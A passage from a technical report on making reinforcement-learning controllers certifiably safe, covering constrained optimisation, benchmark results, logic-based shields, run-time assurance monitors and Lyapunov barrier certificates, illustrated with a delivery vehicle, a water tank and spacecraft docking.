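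Developers can also break the limit by making a policy deterministic before deployment, so that it always takes its most probable action. With a limit of 10%, the vehicle would then always take the slow route, which is safe but wasteful. With a limit of 12%, the optimal policy would take the fast route 56% of the time, so the deterministic version would take it every time and crash in 20% of missions. The test team therefore has to test the version that will be deployed, because the multiplier and cost curves from training describe the policy before it was made deterministic.

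### Tracing a limit and tracing a weight

With a fixed penalty below 22.2 per collision, the vehicle always takes the fast route and breaks the limit. With a higher penalty, it always takes the slow route and earns 1.8 less reward than it could within the limit.

The same weight can also correspond to different limits. If the safety engineers tighten the limit from 10% to 5%, the best policy takes the fast route 17% of the time instead of 44%, but the multiplier stays at 22.2. An assessor who finds a weight of 22.2 in the training code can't tell which limit the developers intended. If the code contains $d = 0.1$, the assessor can compare it directly with SR3.

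Changes elsewhere in the reward can also undo a penalty. At a weight of 25, the vehicle takes the slow route, which scores 5.5 against 5 for the fast route. If the commercial team raises the payment for the fast route from 10 to 12, that route scores 7. The vehicle switches to it, and the collision rate rises from 2% to 20% although the safety term is unchanged. With an explicit limit, the optimal mix of routes would have stayed the same.

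Ramirez and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simple curved problem, in which no fixed penalty weight reaches the constrained optimum. Each weight leads to a solution that either breaks the limit or stays further within it than necessary and performs much worse. They also object that penalties weaken accountability, because developers can lower a penalty's weight and call it tuning, whereas relaxing a stated limit visibly changes the requirement.

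Finding a good penalty weight also takes a lot of computation, because each attempt requires a full training run. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' examples, a developer who wants to remove half of a network's parameters needs seven runs to find a suitable penalty. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot violated the safety limit heavily, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. The difficulty grows with the number of requirements. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a navigation task with penalties for looking the wrong way, entering lava and running out of energy. Once the lava penalty was included, most of the trained policies either broke the rules or navigated badly.

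A constrained objective still contains numbers that have no source in the requirements. Someone has to choose the multiplier's step size, its starting value and often a maximum, and in EASA's terms these would be derived requirements. The maximum can strongly affect training. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learn to heat a building under the constraint that the temperature never leaves the comfort range. Some episodes start outside the range, so no policy can comply. The multiplier climbed to its cap of 100 in all ten runs and stayed there, so the agents in effect trained on a fixed penalty. The configuration file would still have shown a limit of zero. An assessor would notice the problem only from a record of the multiplier over training, so that record belongs in the development log. Allowing a small total violation would let the multiplier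 settle, but, as the paper notes, this changes the specification.

### What Constrained Policy Optimization adds

The Lagrangian method reacts to violations after they happen. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay within the limit or close to it, which matters when a physical machine is learning. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), predicts whether a new policy will stay within the limit before adopting it.

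The prediction uses the *cost advantage* $A_C(s,a)$, which is how much more cost the agent should expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ instead of acting as the current policy usually does. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the best predicted reward that satisfies two conditions:

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

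The expectation is over states that the current policy $\pi_k$ visits, because the developers have data for those states. A new policy will visit others, so the prediction becomes less reliable the more the policy changes. The other condition therefore keeps the new policy inside a *trust region*, where its action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most $\delta$ on average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. CPO also recalculates its multiplier at every update, so the multiplier can increase without violations occurring first.

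Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy then satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy, positive or negative, in any state. This is a guarantee of near-compliance, and how near depends on the numbers. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the excess can be as large as $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100 anyway, so for a limit of 25 the bound rules out nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.05. Close to an obstacle, a small change of steering may well shift the expected cost by more than that.

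The proof also assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly, with true expectations, and that some policy inside the trust region meets the predicted limit. The practical algorithm for neural networks approximates the conditions and estimates the expectations from samples. An update can therefore push the policy over the limit, and the algorithm then makes updates that only reduce cost until the policy is back within it. Because of these approximation errors, Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin to the cost. The guarantee, like the constraint, applies to an average over missions.

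In simulated experiments, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) stayed close to the safety limit throughout training. A Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit, but violations spiked during training. Starting its multiplier at 1,000 prevented the violations in the simplest tasks but greatly reduced the reward.

### Matching the constraint to the requirement

A limit on expected cost is popular partly because cost adds up in the same way as reward, so existing algorithms need little change. Safety engineers often write requirements that such a limit does not capture. The table pairs common wordings with the constraints that fit them. Here $Z$ is the total undiscounted cost of a mission, which for the vehicle is the number of steps in unsafe zones.

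| Wording of the requirement | Constraint | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| On average, missions spend no more than 20 steps in the zones | $\mathbb{E}[Z] \le 20$ | A minority of very bad missions |
| At most 10% of missions enter a zone | Chance constraint: $P(Z > 0) \le 0.1$ | Any number of steps in those 10% |
| The worst 5% of missions average no more than 20 steps | Conditional value at risk: $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(Z) \le 20$ | Some missions above 20 |
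| No mission spends more than 20 steps in the zones | Almost-sure limit: $P(Z \le 20) = 1$ | All 20 steps in a row |
| The drone never comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle | Limit at every step: $P(\text{distance}_t \ge 0.25) = 1$ for all $t$ | No violation at any time |

SR2, as written, belongs in the fourth row, but Imrie and colleagues tested it as if it belonged in the first. SR3 is a chance constraint, and it is equivalent to a limit on expected cost only because a vehicle can crash at most once per mission.

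*Chance constraints* are generally hard to train for directly, and Wachi and colleagues say that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation uses the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state never exceeds the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. An engineer who wants the probability below 10% can therefore keep the expected number of steps below 0.1. This guarantees the requirement but can be much stricter than necessary. If one mission in a hundred enters an unsafe zone and stays for 20 steps, the expected number is 0.2, so the engineer would reject the policy even though its probability of entering the zone is only 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a well-chosen cumulative cost can imply the probabilistic constraint, but that the two are not equivalent.

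*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction $\beta$ of missions:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - \nu,\, 0)\big]\Big\}$$

If a fifth of missions spend 60 steps in the zones, the CVaR for the worst fifth is 60, however few steps the others spend there. CVaR suits harm that comes in degrees, such as exposure or lost separation. It adds nothing for a yes-or-no event, because it only rescales the event's probability. Under any policy where 10% of missions end in a collision, the worst 10% all contain one.

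To satisfy an *almost-sure* limit on a mission's total, the agent needs something like the step counter that the delivery vehicle lacked. PPOSauté provides this by adding the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations.

Limits that apply at every step suit hazards for which a single violation is unacceptable. According to Wachi and colleagues, researchers use them for applications such as planetary exploration and medical treatment, where they often want the agent to be safe even while it learns. But these limits may be impossible to meet, as in the building whose temperature starts outside the comfort range.

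None of the constraints on mission outcomes would prevent the vehicle from mixing the two routes. Collisions happen in 10% of missions, but that average doesn't show that some missions carried double the risk. To exclude the fast route, the engineers have to limit the risk at each decision. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) defines the constraint in this stronger way, requiring expected future cost to be below the limit from every state. A vehicle that has just turned onto the fast route faces a 20% risk, so only the slow route remains, and the average reward falls from 7.8 to 6. Taken literally, the definition is too strong, since even the slow route must include states a moment before a crash. An engineer would probably apply it only where the vehicle still has a choice.

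### How well trained agents keep to their limits

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with a separate cost signal, which gave researchers a common test. Stooke and colleagues used it for their PID method. The delivery vehicle trained in its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which appeared in 2023. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), agents in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks incur costs for touching or displacing hazards and for leaving safe regions, while agents in its velocity tasks incur costs for going too fast. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the benchmark limits expected cumulative cost, usually to 25 per episode. The benchmark therefore tests the constraint in the first row of the table.

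CRAX is a faster successor that runs on graphics processors. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty (24 settings), with 500 million steps and ten training runs for each method. They averaged the cost over 128 test episodes and called a policy safe if the average was below 25. All the methods below build on PPO, a standard learning algorithm, or on similar updates.

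| Method | How it treats cost | Settings within the limit (of 24) | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 1,244.7 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty with a weight of 1 | 12 | 418.0 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian multiplier | 23 | 25.3 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with PID control | 19 | 26.5 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region with a cost limit | 20 | 32.5 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 17 | 29.0 |
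| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 36.3 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the observations | 6 | 480.5 |

Counting the settings in which a method exceeded the limit makes some methods look worse than they are. PPOPID exceeded it in five settings, but never by more than 1.5. The fixed penalty led to much larger violations. With the same weight of 1, the average cost was 0.4 for a humanoid robot with a speed limit and 418 for an agent that had to push a block past hazards. This is strong evidence that a weight does not encode a limit, although Tomilin and colleagues could presumably have found a better weight for each task.

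PPOSauté's poor results show that a method's label can mislead. It was designed for the almost-sure limit, which is stricter than the one in the test, but it often behaved like an agent with no limit. The outcome depended heavily on the discount applied to the budget. At one value the agents ignored the constraint, and at another they mostly complied but earned negative reward in two of the three tasks that Tomilin and colleagues checked.

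PPOLag complied most often but lost reward. On the easiest version of a navigation task it earned 34.3, against 36.6 for unconstrained PPO, but on the hardest version it earned only 7.0 against 25.7. With the humanoid, it lost more than half of the reward even on the easiest level. Not all of this loss was necessary for safety. On the easiest block-pushing task, FOCOPS complied with almost no loss of reward, earning 64.3 with a safety cost of 24.4, while PPO earned 64.5 with a cost of 227.7. On the same task, changing a general PPO setting unrelated to safety raised PPOLag's reward from 25 to 81 in a shorter set of runs, with the cost still at about 25.

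An agent can also stay within a safety limit by achieving almost nothing. On the hardest level of a walking task for a six-legged robot, five of the constrained methods stayed far below the limit but earned a reward of at most 0.1, against 15.6 for PPO. All five count as safe on that level, but they would not have met a requirement like SR1, which sets a minimum success rate.

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the limit for PPOLag. Tightening it from 25 to 15 lowered reward much more than loosening it to 35 raised reward. Agents that learned from camera images instead of range readings earned less reward and did not reliably meet the limit.

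A method can break the safety limit during training without this showing in its final results. On the easiest humanoid speed task, P3O ended below the limit, but its cost during training exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average. PPOLag and PPOPID also exceeded the limit during training. FOCOPS did not, but it barely learned to walk. On block-pushing and circling tasks, all four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked broke the limit noticeably, because an agent has to find out what is unsafe before it can avoid it.

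*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports violation rates during training on three simulated driving tasks. The rates ranged from 47% to 90% with the classical multiplier and from 53% to 85% with PID control. A newer controller that estimates and cancels disturbances reduced them to between 21% and 50%, which is still far too high for a machine that learns among people.

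Several methods in CRAX settled just below the limit of 25, with average costs of 24.5 to 24.9. If costs are spread evenly around the average, nearly half of those episodes exceed the limit. If a requirement applied the limit to every mission, a policy like this would fail it on nearly half of them.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) trained a Lagrangian agent to decide how long to wait between control commands, with a violation budget of 1%. On a pendulum, the best policy saved during training committed violations 8% of the time, and the final policy 43%. On a simulated quadrotor, the figures were 35% and 59%. On a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the final policies often failed early and ended the episode, which the average cost did not reflect. The paper's own method, which replaces the agent's choice whenever it predicts a violation, had no violations.

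## Blocking unsafe actions during training

A limit on expected cost holds only on average, and agents often break it many times while they learn. Engineers who cannot accept this can instead write the safety requirement in formal logic and place a component between the agent and its environment to block any action that could lead to a violation. The agent then explores among the remaining actions, and the component can stay in place after training.

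### Requirements in temporal logic

These requirements are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe sequences of events. LTL combines ordinary connectives such as ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (implies) with the time operators $G$ ("always"), $F$ ("eventually") and $X$ ("at the next time step").

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The vehicle never hits the obstacle | $G\,\neg\text{collision}$ |
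| The vehicle reaches the goal at some point | $F\,\text{goal}$ |
| The robot never stays on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | $G\,\neg(\text{bomb} \land X\,\text{bomb} \land XX\,\text{bomb})$ |

The requirements about the obstacle and the bomb are *safety specifications*. A run breaks one at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Reaching the goal is not a safety specification, because a vehicle that has not arrived yet may still do so. Blocking actions can enforce only safety specifications, so it cannot ensure that the vehicle reaches the goal. A vehicle that never moves would satisfy $G\,\neg\text{collision}$.

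Only one of the delivery vehicle's three requirements fits this form. SR2, the limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones, is a safety specification because a twenty-first step violates it irreversibly. SR1 and SR3 are percentages over many missions, while an LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time. Engineers would have to tighten SR3 to "never collide" or use a probabilistic version of the logic.

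### From a formula to a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call the blocking component a *shield* and compute it before training starts.

Software first translates the formula into an *automaton*, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them as events occur. For SR2, the automaton would need 21 states to count from 0 to 20 steps in unsafe zones, and an error state for the 21st step.

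The engineers also write an *abstraction*, a simplified finite model of how the environment can respond to each action. It needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification. But it must be conservative, meaning that anything that can happen in the real environment can also happen in the abstraction.

The software combines the automaton and the abstraction into a *safety game*. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent then chooses an action. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. Because the environment is an opponent, the agent has to be safe against everything the abstraction permits, however unlikely.

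The *winning region* $W$ contains the game states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever. To find it, the software starts with every state except the error state and removes those where some observation would leave the agent without an action that leads to a remaining state. Removing these states can leave the agent without such an action in other states, so the software repeats the step until there is nothing more to remove. For example, a car speeding towards a cliff may still be a metre from the edge when no action can save it. The software removes that state, then the states from which the car cannot avoid it, and so on until it reaches states where braking still works.

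If the game is in state $g$ and the agent observes $l$, the shield allows the actions

$$\{a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\}$$

where $\delta$ gives the next game state.

Engineers can place the shield before or after the agent's choice of action. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This second kind also works with a policy that is already frozen, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can instead submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

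When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action, the engineers can either give the rejected action a penalty or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. If they credit it with the replacement's reward, the agent has no reason to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. A penalty discourages unsafe actions but does not guarantee that the final policy is free of them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield running after training in both cases.

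### A water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out every second. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance, and the agent has to learn when to open the valve to save energy. The specification is

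$$\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0)\; \land\; G(\text{level} < 100) \\
\land\; & G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \to (XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close})\big) \\
\land\; & G\big((\text{close} \land X\,\text{open}) \to (XX\,\text{open} \land XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

An engineer can check the resulting shield by hand. If the valve opens at 93 litres, it has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 6 litres flow in during that time and none flow out, which raises the level to 99. Opening the valve at 94 could raise the level to 100, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. Closing the valve at 4 litres could let the level fall to 1, and closing it at 3 could empty the tank, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. The specification doesn't state these thresholds, which follow from combining the level limits with the wear rule.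 An engineer who wrote them by hand could easily overlook this interaction.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the software computed the shield in less than a second. Agents learned an optimal policy with or without the shield under two learning algorithms, but those with the shield learned it much sooner.

The same study includes harder tasks. A simulated car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's score. In a grid world with a moving opponent, penalizing agents for corrected actions worsened their results. The only agent that found the shortest path submitted three ranked actions at a time and received no penalty for the ones the shield rejected.

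### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no run with the shield breaks the specification, during training or afterwards, if the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, the shield's observations are correct, and the run starts inside the winning region. If random placement put the delivery vehicle inside overlapping unsafe zones, more than 20 steps from the nearest exit, no shield could keep it from violating SR2.

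They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then force a violation. Learning algorithms that converge to an optimal policy in ordinary tasks still do so with a shield if the agent receives the shield's current state as an input. That input would give the delivery vehicle the step counter it lacked, since a shield for SR2 has to keep that count.

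The shield's guarantees don't hold if the environment does something the abstraction excludes. The game counts such an event as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work where the abstraction is right. In the tank's game, the software merges all such events into a single "paradise" state from which the agent always wins. Every action is acceptable in that state, so the shield, as constructed, would stop blocking actions after the first one. An engineer would want to add an alarm and a safe fallback for this case.

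Worst-case reasoning also fails when every action carries some risk. On a slippery path beside lava, any step might end in the lava, so the winning region could be empty. *Probabilistic* shields instead allow actions up to a chosen level of risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes such a shield before training by working out the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching the lava. Even when the risk of each action is limited, risk accumulates over a mission, so an agent that takes a 1% risk 100 times has a 63% chance of an accident.

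### Letting the logic write the reward

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) also starts from an LTL formula, but uses it to generate the reward rather than to block actions. The method can handle goals as well as safety.

In one task, a robot on a 40 × 40 grid has to visit one region, then go to a target and stay there, while avoiding unsafe squares. Where it should go next depends on whether it has already made the first visit, so a policy based only on its position isn't enough. The agent therefore learns a policy over pairs $(s, q)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment and $q$ is the current state of the formula's automaton. These pairs are the states of the *product* of the environment and the automaton. The agent can track $q$ as it acts, so nobody has to build a model of the environment.

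The automaton has one or more sets of *accepting* states, and a run satisfies the formula if it visits every set infinitely often. The algorithm keeps a list of the sets that the agent still has to visit. When the agent enters a set on the list, the algorithm gives a reward and removes that set, and it starts a new list once the agent has visited them all. This helps traceability because the reward follows mechanically from the requirement, so nobody has to justify a hand-picked value such as a collision penalty of 10.

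The guarantees apply to environments with finitely many states, in the limit where the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. One theorem states that the algorithm will find a policy that satisfies the formula if one exists, but the paper's definition of "satisfies" requires only a nonzero probability of doing so. A second, more useful theorem states that the learned policy has the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula.

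That theorem depends on a suitable discount factor. Suppose one route has an 80% chance of reaching the target in one step, and another is certain to reach it in ten. With a discount factor of 0.9 at every step, the risky route is worth 0.72 of the value of being at the target and the certain route 0.35, so the agent would take the risky one. Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest a rule that discounts only the steps that earn a reward, which removes the advantage of arriving early.

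While the agent learns, the algorithm also counts how often each action leads to each next state, and uses these counts to estimate the probability of satisfying the formula. This estimate is the "certificate" in the title. In two grid tasks, the final estimates matched those of PRISM, the model checker that Imrie and colleagues used for the delivery vehicle. The certificate estimates the best probability any policy could achieve, so it describes the frozen policy only if learning has converged.

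For continuous environments, Hasanbeig and colleagues use neural networks and offer experiments instead of proofs. Their method also does not prevent accidents during training. When the robot enters an unsafe square, it can no longer satisfy the formula, so the episode ends and a new one begins. This is fine in a simulator, but a physical robot would still need a shield.

### What an assessor can inspect

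A shield restores much of the traceability that a neural network lacks. An assessor can read the four clauses of the tank's specification and compare each with a plain-language requirement. The shield is conventional software with a few hundred states. A second team could recompute it from the same formula, or test every state, without knowing anything about the learning algorithm.

A shield may also help with assurance levels. EASA's ban on lowering levels applies to items inside a learned component, and a shield sits outside it. An applicant could develop the shield to the higher level and argue that the policy needs less rigour. This argument would need EASA's agreement, and EASA would ask for evidence that the abstraction is correct.

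The developers can also log every intervention, with the situation, the action the agent proposed and the action that replaced it. If interventions become rarer during training, the agent is learning to stay safe without help. Many interventions in one situation may mean that the reward is badly written. The log should also record every observation that contradicts the abstraction, since each one is direct evidence that the proof no longer applies.

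The convenience of the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding* can undermine this, because the tool generates the environment model automatically and users don't have to write or inspect it. The model is in a readable format, though, and a certification project would need someone independent to read it.

### Agents that lean on the monitor

A certifier needs to know how the agent would behave if the shield failed. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to find out. *Run-time assurance* is a family of methods, including post-posed shields, in which a monitor intervenes when the agent's action would make the system unsafe.

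The study compared four monitors. *Simplex* monitors hand control to a simple backup controller at the last moment, while *active set-invariance filters* (ASIF) make the smallest change to the action that keeps the system safe. Each kind comes in two versions. An *explicit* monitor checks the state against a set of safe states that engineers defined beforehand, and an *implicit* one simulates the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the system safe.

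The team also varied what the agent learned from the monitor. Some agents trained without a monitor, and only some of these were penalized for breaking the safety limits. Others trained with a monitor. When it intervened, they received no penalty, received a small penalty, or learned from data in which the monitor's action replaced their own. The team trained ten agents for each combination and tested each agent 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off.

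The tasks were keeping a pendulum upright, which was the easiest, and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions from a starting distance of 100 to 150 metres. The speed limit fell as the craft approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to about 0.24 at the edge of the docking region, where the craft had to be moving at less than 0.2. The table gives results for two-dimensional docking with the learning algorithm PPO.

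| Monitor | Training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Violations per run, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | Penalty only, no monitor | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| | Monitor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 154.9 |
| | Monitor and penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Implicit simplex | Penalty only, no monitor | 91% | 93% | 1.0 |
| | Monitor, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 147.8 |
| | Monitor and penalty | 73% | 46% | 147.6 |
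| Explicit ASIF | Penalty only, no monitor | 68% | 69% | 1.2 |
| | Monitor, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 126.8 |
| | Monitor and penalty | 93% | 80% | 152.8 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the monitor, and that training with one always carries this risk. Not every agent in a batch became dependent, so the random seed matters too. An agent that receives no penalty can become dependent because the monitor is part of its environment and always slows the craft down, so the agent has no incentive to avoid flying too fast. Penalties made dependence less likely but did not prevent it.

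The test for dependence on the monitor is whether reward or success drops sharply when the monitor is turned off. This test misses an important case, in which agents can do the task without the monitor but not safely. Agents trained with the explicit simplex monitor and no penalty docked in 83% of runs without it, compared with 85% with it, but without it they broke the safety limits about 155 times in runs that lasted an average of 230 steps.

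Even the best agents averaged about one violation per run with the monitor off. Although this is a good result under a limit on expected cost, it violates a specification that begins with $G$ ("always"). Removing the shield after training therefore gives up the guarantee, however well the agent has learned.

A monitor can also make a competent policy fail. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with a penalty and no monitor docked in 80% of runs when they ran without one. With the implicit ASIF filter on, they docked in 3% of runs because the filter intervened at every step.

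If accidents during training are acceptable, Hamilton and colleagues advise developers to penalise violations and train without a monitor. If they are not, they advise using a monitor and penalising the agent for each intervention. They recommend explicit simplex monitors and consider a good reward function more important than safe exploration. They found that replacing the agent's action in the training data worked badly with PPO. Agents trained this way kept the pendulum upright for the full 200 steps with the monitor but for only 65 without it.

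The evidence that agents depend on monitors is stronger than the evidence for how the monitors rank. Agents trained with a penalty and no monitor should do about equally well in every batch when the monitor is off, but their success rate in two-dimensional docking ranged from 68% to 93%. With ten agents per batch, chance could explain much of the difference between monitors, but not a fall from 96% to 23% in the same agents. Agents trained with the second learning algorithm, SAC, hardly ever docked under any conditions, so their results add little on this task.

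The three-dimensional results also contain a discrepancy. With some simplex monitors, certain agents triggered no interventions when the monitor was on but averaged about one violation per run when it was off. If the monitor never acted, both sets of runs should look alike. An assessor would have to find out whether the monitor let small violations through or the two counts measure different things.

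*Learning When to Act* reports a clearer benefit from training with a monitor. Its agents try to wait as long as possible between control commands. When the developers removed both the monitor's override and the penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on the cart and pole. Removing the penalty may account for some of the difference. In another variant, in which the agent could not choose its waiting time, the override acted on 81% of the steps on the pendulum. The backup was doing most of the controlling, which would have been obvious from an intervention log.

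A policy's dependence on the monitor removes a layer of protection, even if the monitor stays in the product. Suppose the monitor fails in one mission in 10,000 and the policy alone would cause a violation in one mission in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a violation gets through once in ten million missions. If the policy relies on the monitor in every mission, one gets through once in 10,000. The test plan should therefore include simulator runs with the monitor off, and count violations as well as successes.

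### When the abstraction may be wrong

The main objection to shielding is that its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the abstraction. If the tank's valve wears and lets in 2.5 litres a second instead of 2, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 100.5 after three seconds. The tank would overflow even though the shield worked as designed.

Alshiekh and colleagues accept this as the main weakness of their approach but consider it unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, nobody can tell which actions to allow without some model of that environment. This is persuasive, since the alternative is to find out which actions are unsafe by taking them. They add that the model can be coarse. The tank's abstraction omits the heater, whose energy use is the difficult part of the task, and such details don't affect how much computation is needed to construct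 the shield. Checking a few bounds on flow rates is much easier than validating a whole simulator.

Engineers can also allow for wear by widening the bounds, but wider bounds restrict the agent more. If they assume an inflow of up to 10 litres a second, the shield can't let the agent open the valve above 69 litres, which rules out almost a third of the tank. If they assume 40, opening the valve for three seconds could cause an overflow at any water level, so no shield exists, and they would find this out before training.

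For a robot on an unfamiliar floor, engineers may not know the bounds, and recent work tries to learn them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps updating the shield with data the agent collects. To improve the model, the agent has to try actions that the current shield would block, so it gives up some safety early on for a better shield later. Rare events are a particular problem for learned models. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that one earlier method of estimating transition probabilities requires engineers to know the smallest probability in advance. Without such a bound, no amount of data can rule out an event that has not happened yet.

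The environment may also change after the shield is in place. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) deals with systems whose behaviour depends on quantities the agent can't observe, such as the weight of a delivery vehicle's cargo. The shield adapts during operation, using a learned representation of the current dynamics. In the paper's experiments, this improved safety with several learning algorithms, which is encouraging but not a proof.

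A game with finitely many states can only approximate a continuous system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) handles unknown continuous dynamics with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict what will happen next and how uncertain the prediction is. The engineers don't have to write down the dynamics, but they do have to assume that disturbances stay within known bounds, that sensor noise follows a normal distribution with known variances, and that a small change in the state or action never causes a disproportionately large change in what follows. An assessor can examine each assumption separately. For the delivery vehicle, the last would be the hardest to defend, because a wheel that catches the edge of an obstacle can change the vehicle's motion abruptly.

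## Certifying the finished policy rather than its training

A post-posed shield can guard a frozen policy regardless of who trained it. Under the property-based view of certification, an authority could go further and judge the policy without considering its training. On this view, training is only a search through possible policies. Two policies with the same weights behave identically, even if one comes from a well-documented project and the other from a lucky random seed. The assessor can examine the policy directly, so a training record is indirect evidence at best.

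The York delivery vehicle gives this view some support, because only tests of the finished policy exposed the vehicle's failure. Similarly, mathematicians accept a valid proof without asking how its author found it. EASA insists on examining training as well, but its position would be harder to defend if someone could prove that a policy is safe or test it rigorously enough.

### What a certificate has to satisfy

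*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) certifies policies by proof. The certificate is a function $V$ that assigns a number to every state. $V$ is a small neural network that the developers train alongside the policy.

The engineers first define three sets of states: the starting states $X_I$, the goal states $X_G$ and the unsafe states $X_U$. They also need a model $f$ that gives the next state for any state and action. The certificate is valid if there are numbers $\alpha > \beta$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

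$$\begin{aligned}
V(x) &\le \beta && \text{for every } x \in X_I \\
V(x) &\ge \alpha && \text{for every } x \in X_U \\
V(x) - V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) &\ge \varepsilon && \text{for every } x \notin X_G \text{ with } V(x) \le \beta
\end{aligned}$$

$V$ can be pictured as height. The system starts at or below $\beta$, and every step takes it at least $\varepsilon$ lower until it reaches the goal. It therefore stays safe, because it can't climb to $\alpha$, where the unsafe states begin. It also can't descend forever, because $V$ has a lowest value $m$, so it must reach the goal within $(\beta - m)/\varepsilon$ steps. Control engineers call a function that keeps decreasing a Lyapunov function and one that separates safe from unsafe states a barrier function, hence the name *Lyapunov barrier certificate*.

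The main benefit of a certificate is that its conditions each involve only a single step. Without one, a verifier would have to reason about whole runs, with a separate copy of the policy network for every time step.

The proof of arrival puts only a loose limit on how long arrival takes. Mandal and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, and give goal states a value of −10. If $V$ never falls below −10, the proof guarantees arrival only within 110 million steps. In simulation, controllers that docked reliably mostly took between 50 and 60 steps. A requirement like SR1, under which the delivery vehicle must arrive before its energy runs out, would need a separate argument.

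### Training against counterexamples

A neural network verifier is a program that either finds a counterexample, meaning an input that breaks a stated condition, or proves that none exists. This can take a very long time because the problem is NP-complete for the kind of network used here. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that the word "certificate" does not imply that it can be checked efficiently.

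Mandal and colleagues combine the verifier with training in a loop, known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Train an initial controller with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Train the controller and the certificate together on sampled states. The loss is positive wherever a condition fails or holds by too small a margin, and training continues until it reaches zero.
3. Run the verifier over all states in the region, including those that nobody sampled.
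4. If it finds a counterexample, add several states near it to the training data and return to step 2. If it finds none, stop.

The developers add neighbouring states so that the networks learn to behave well around the counterexample instead of just memorising it.

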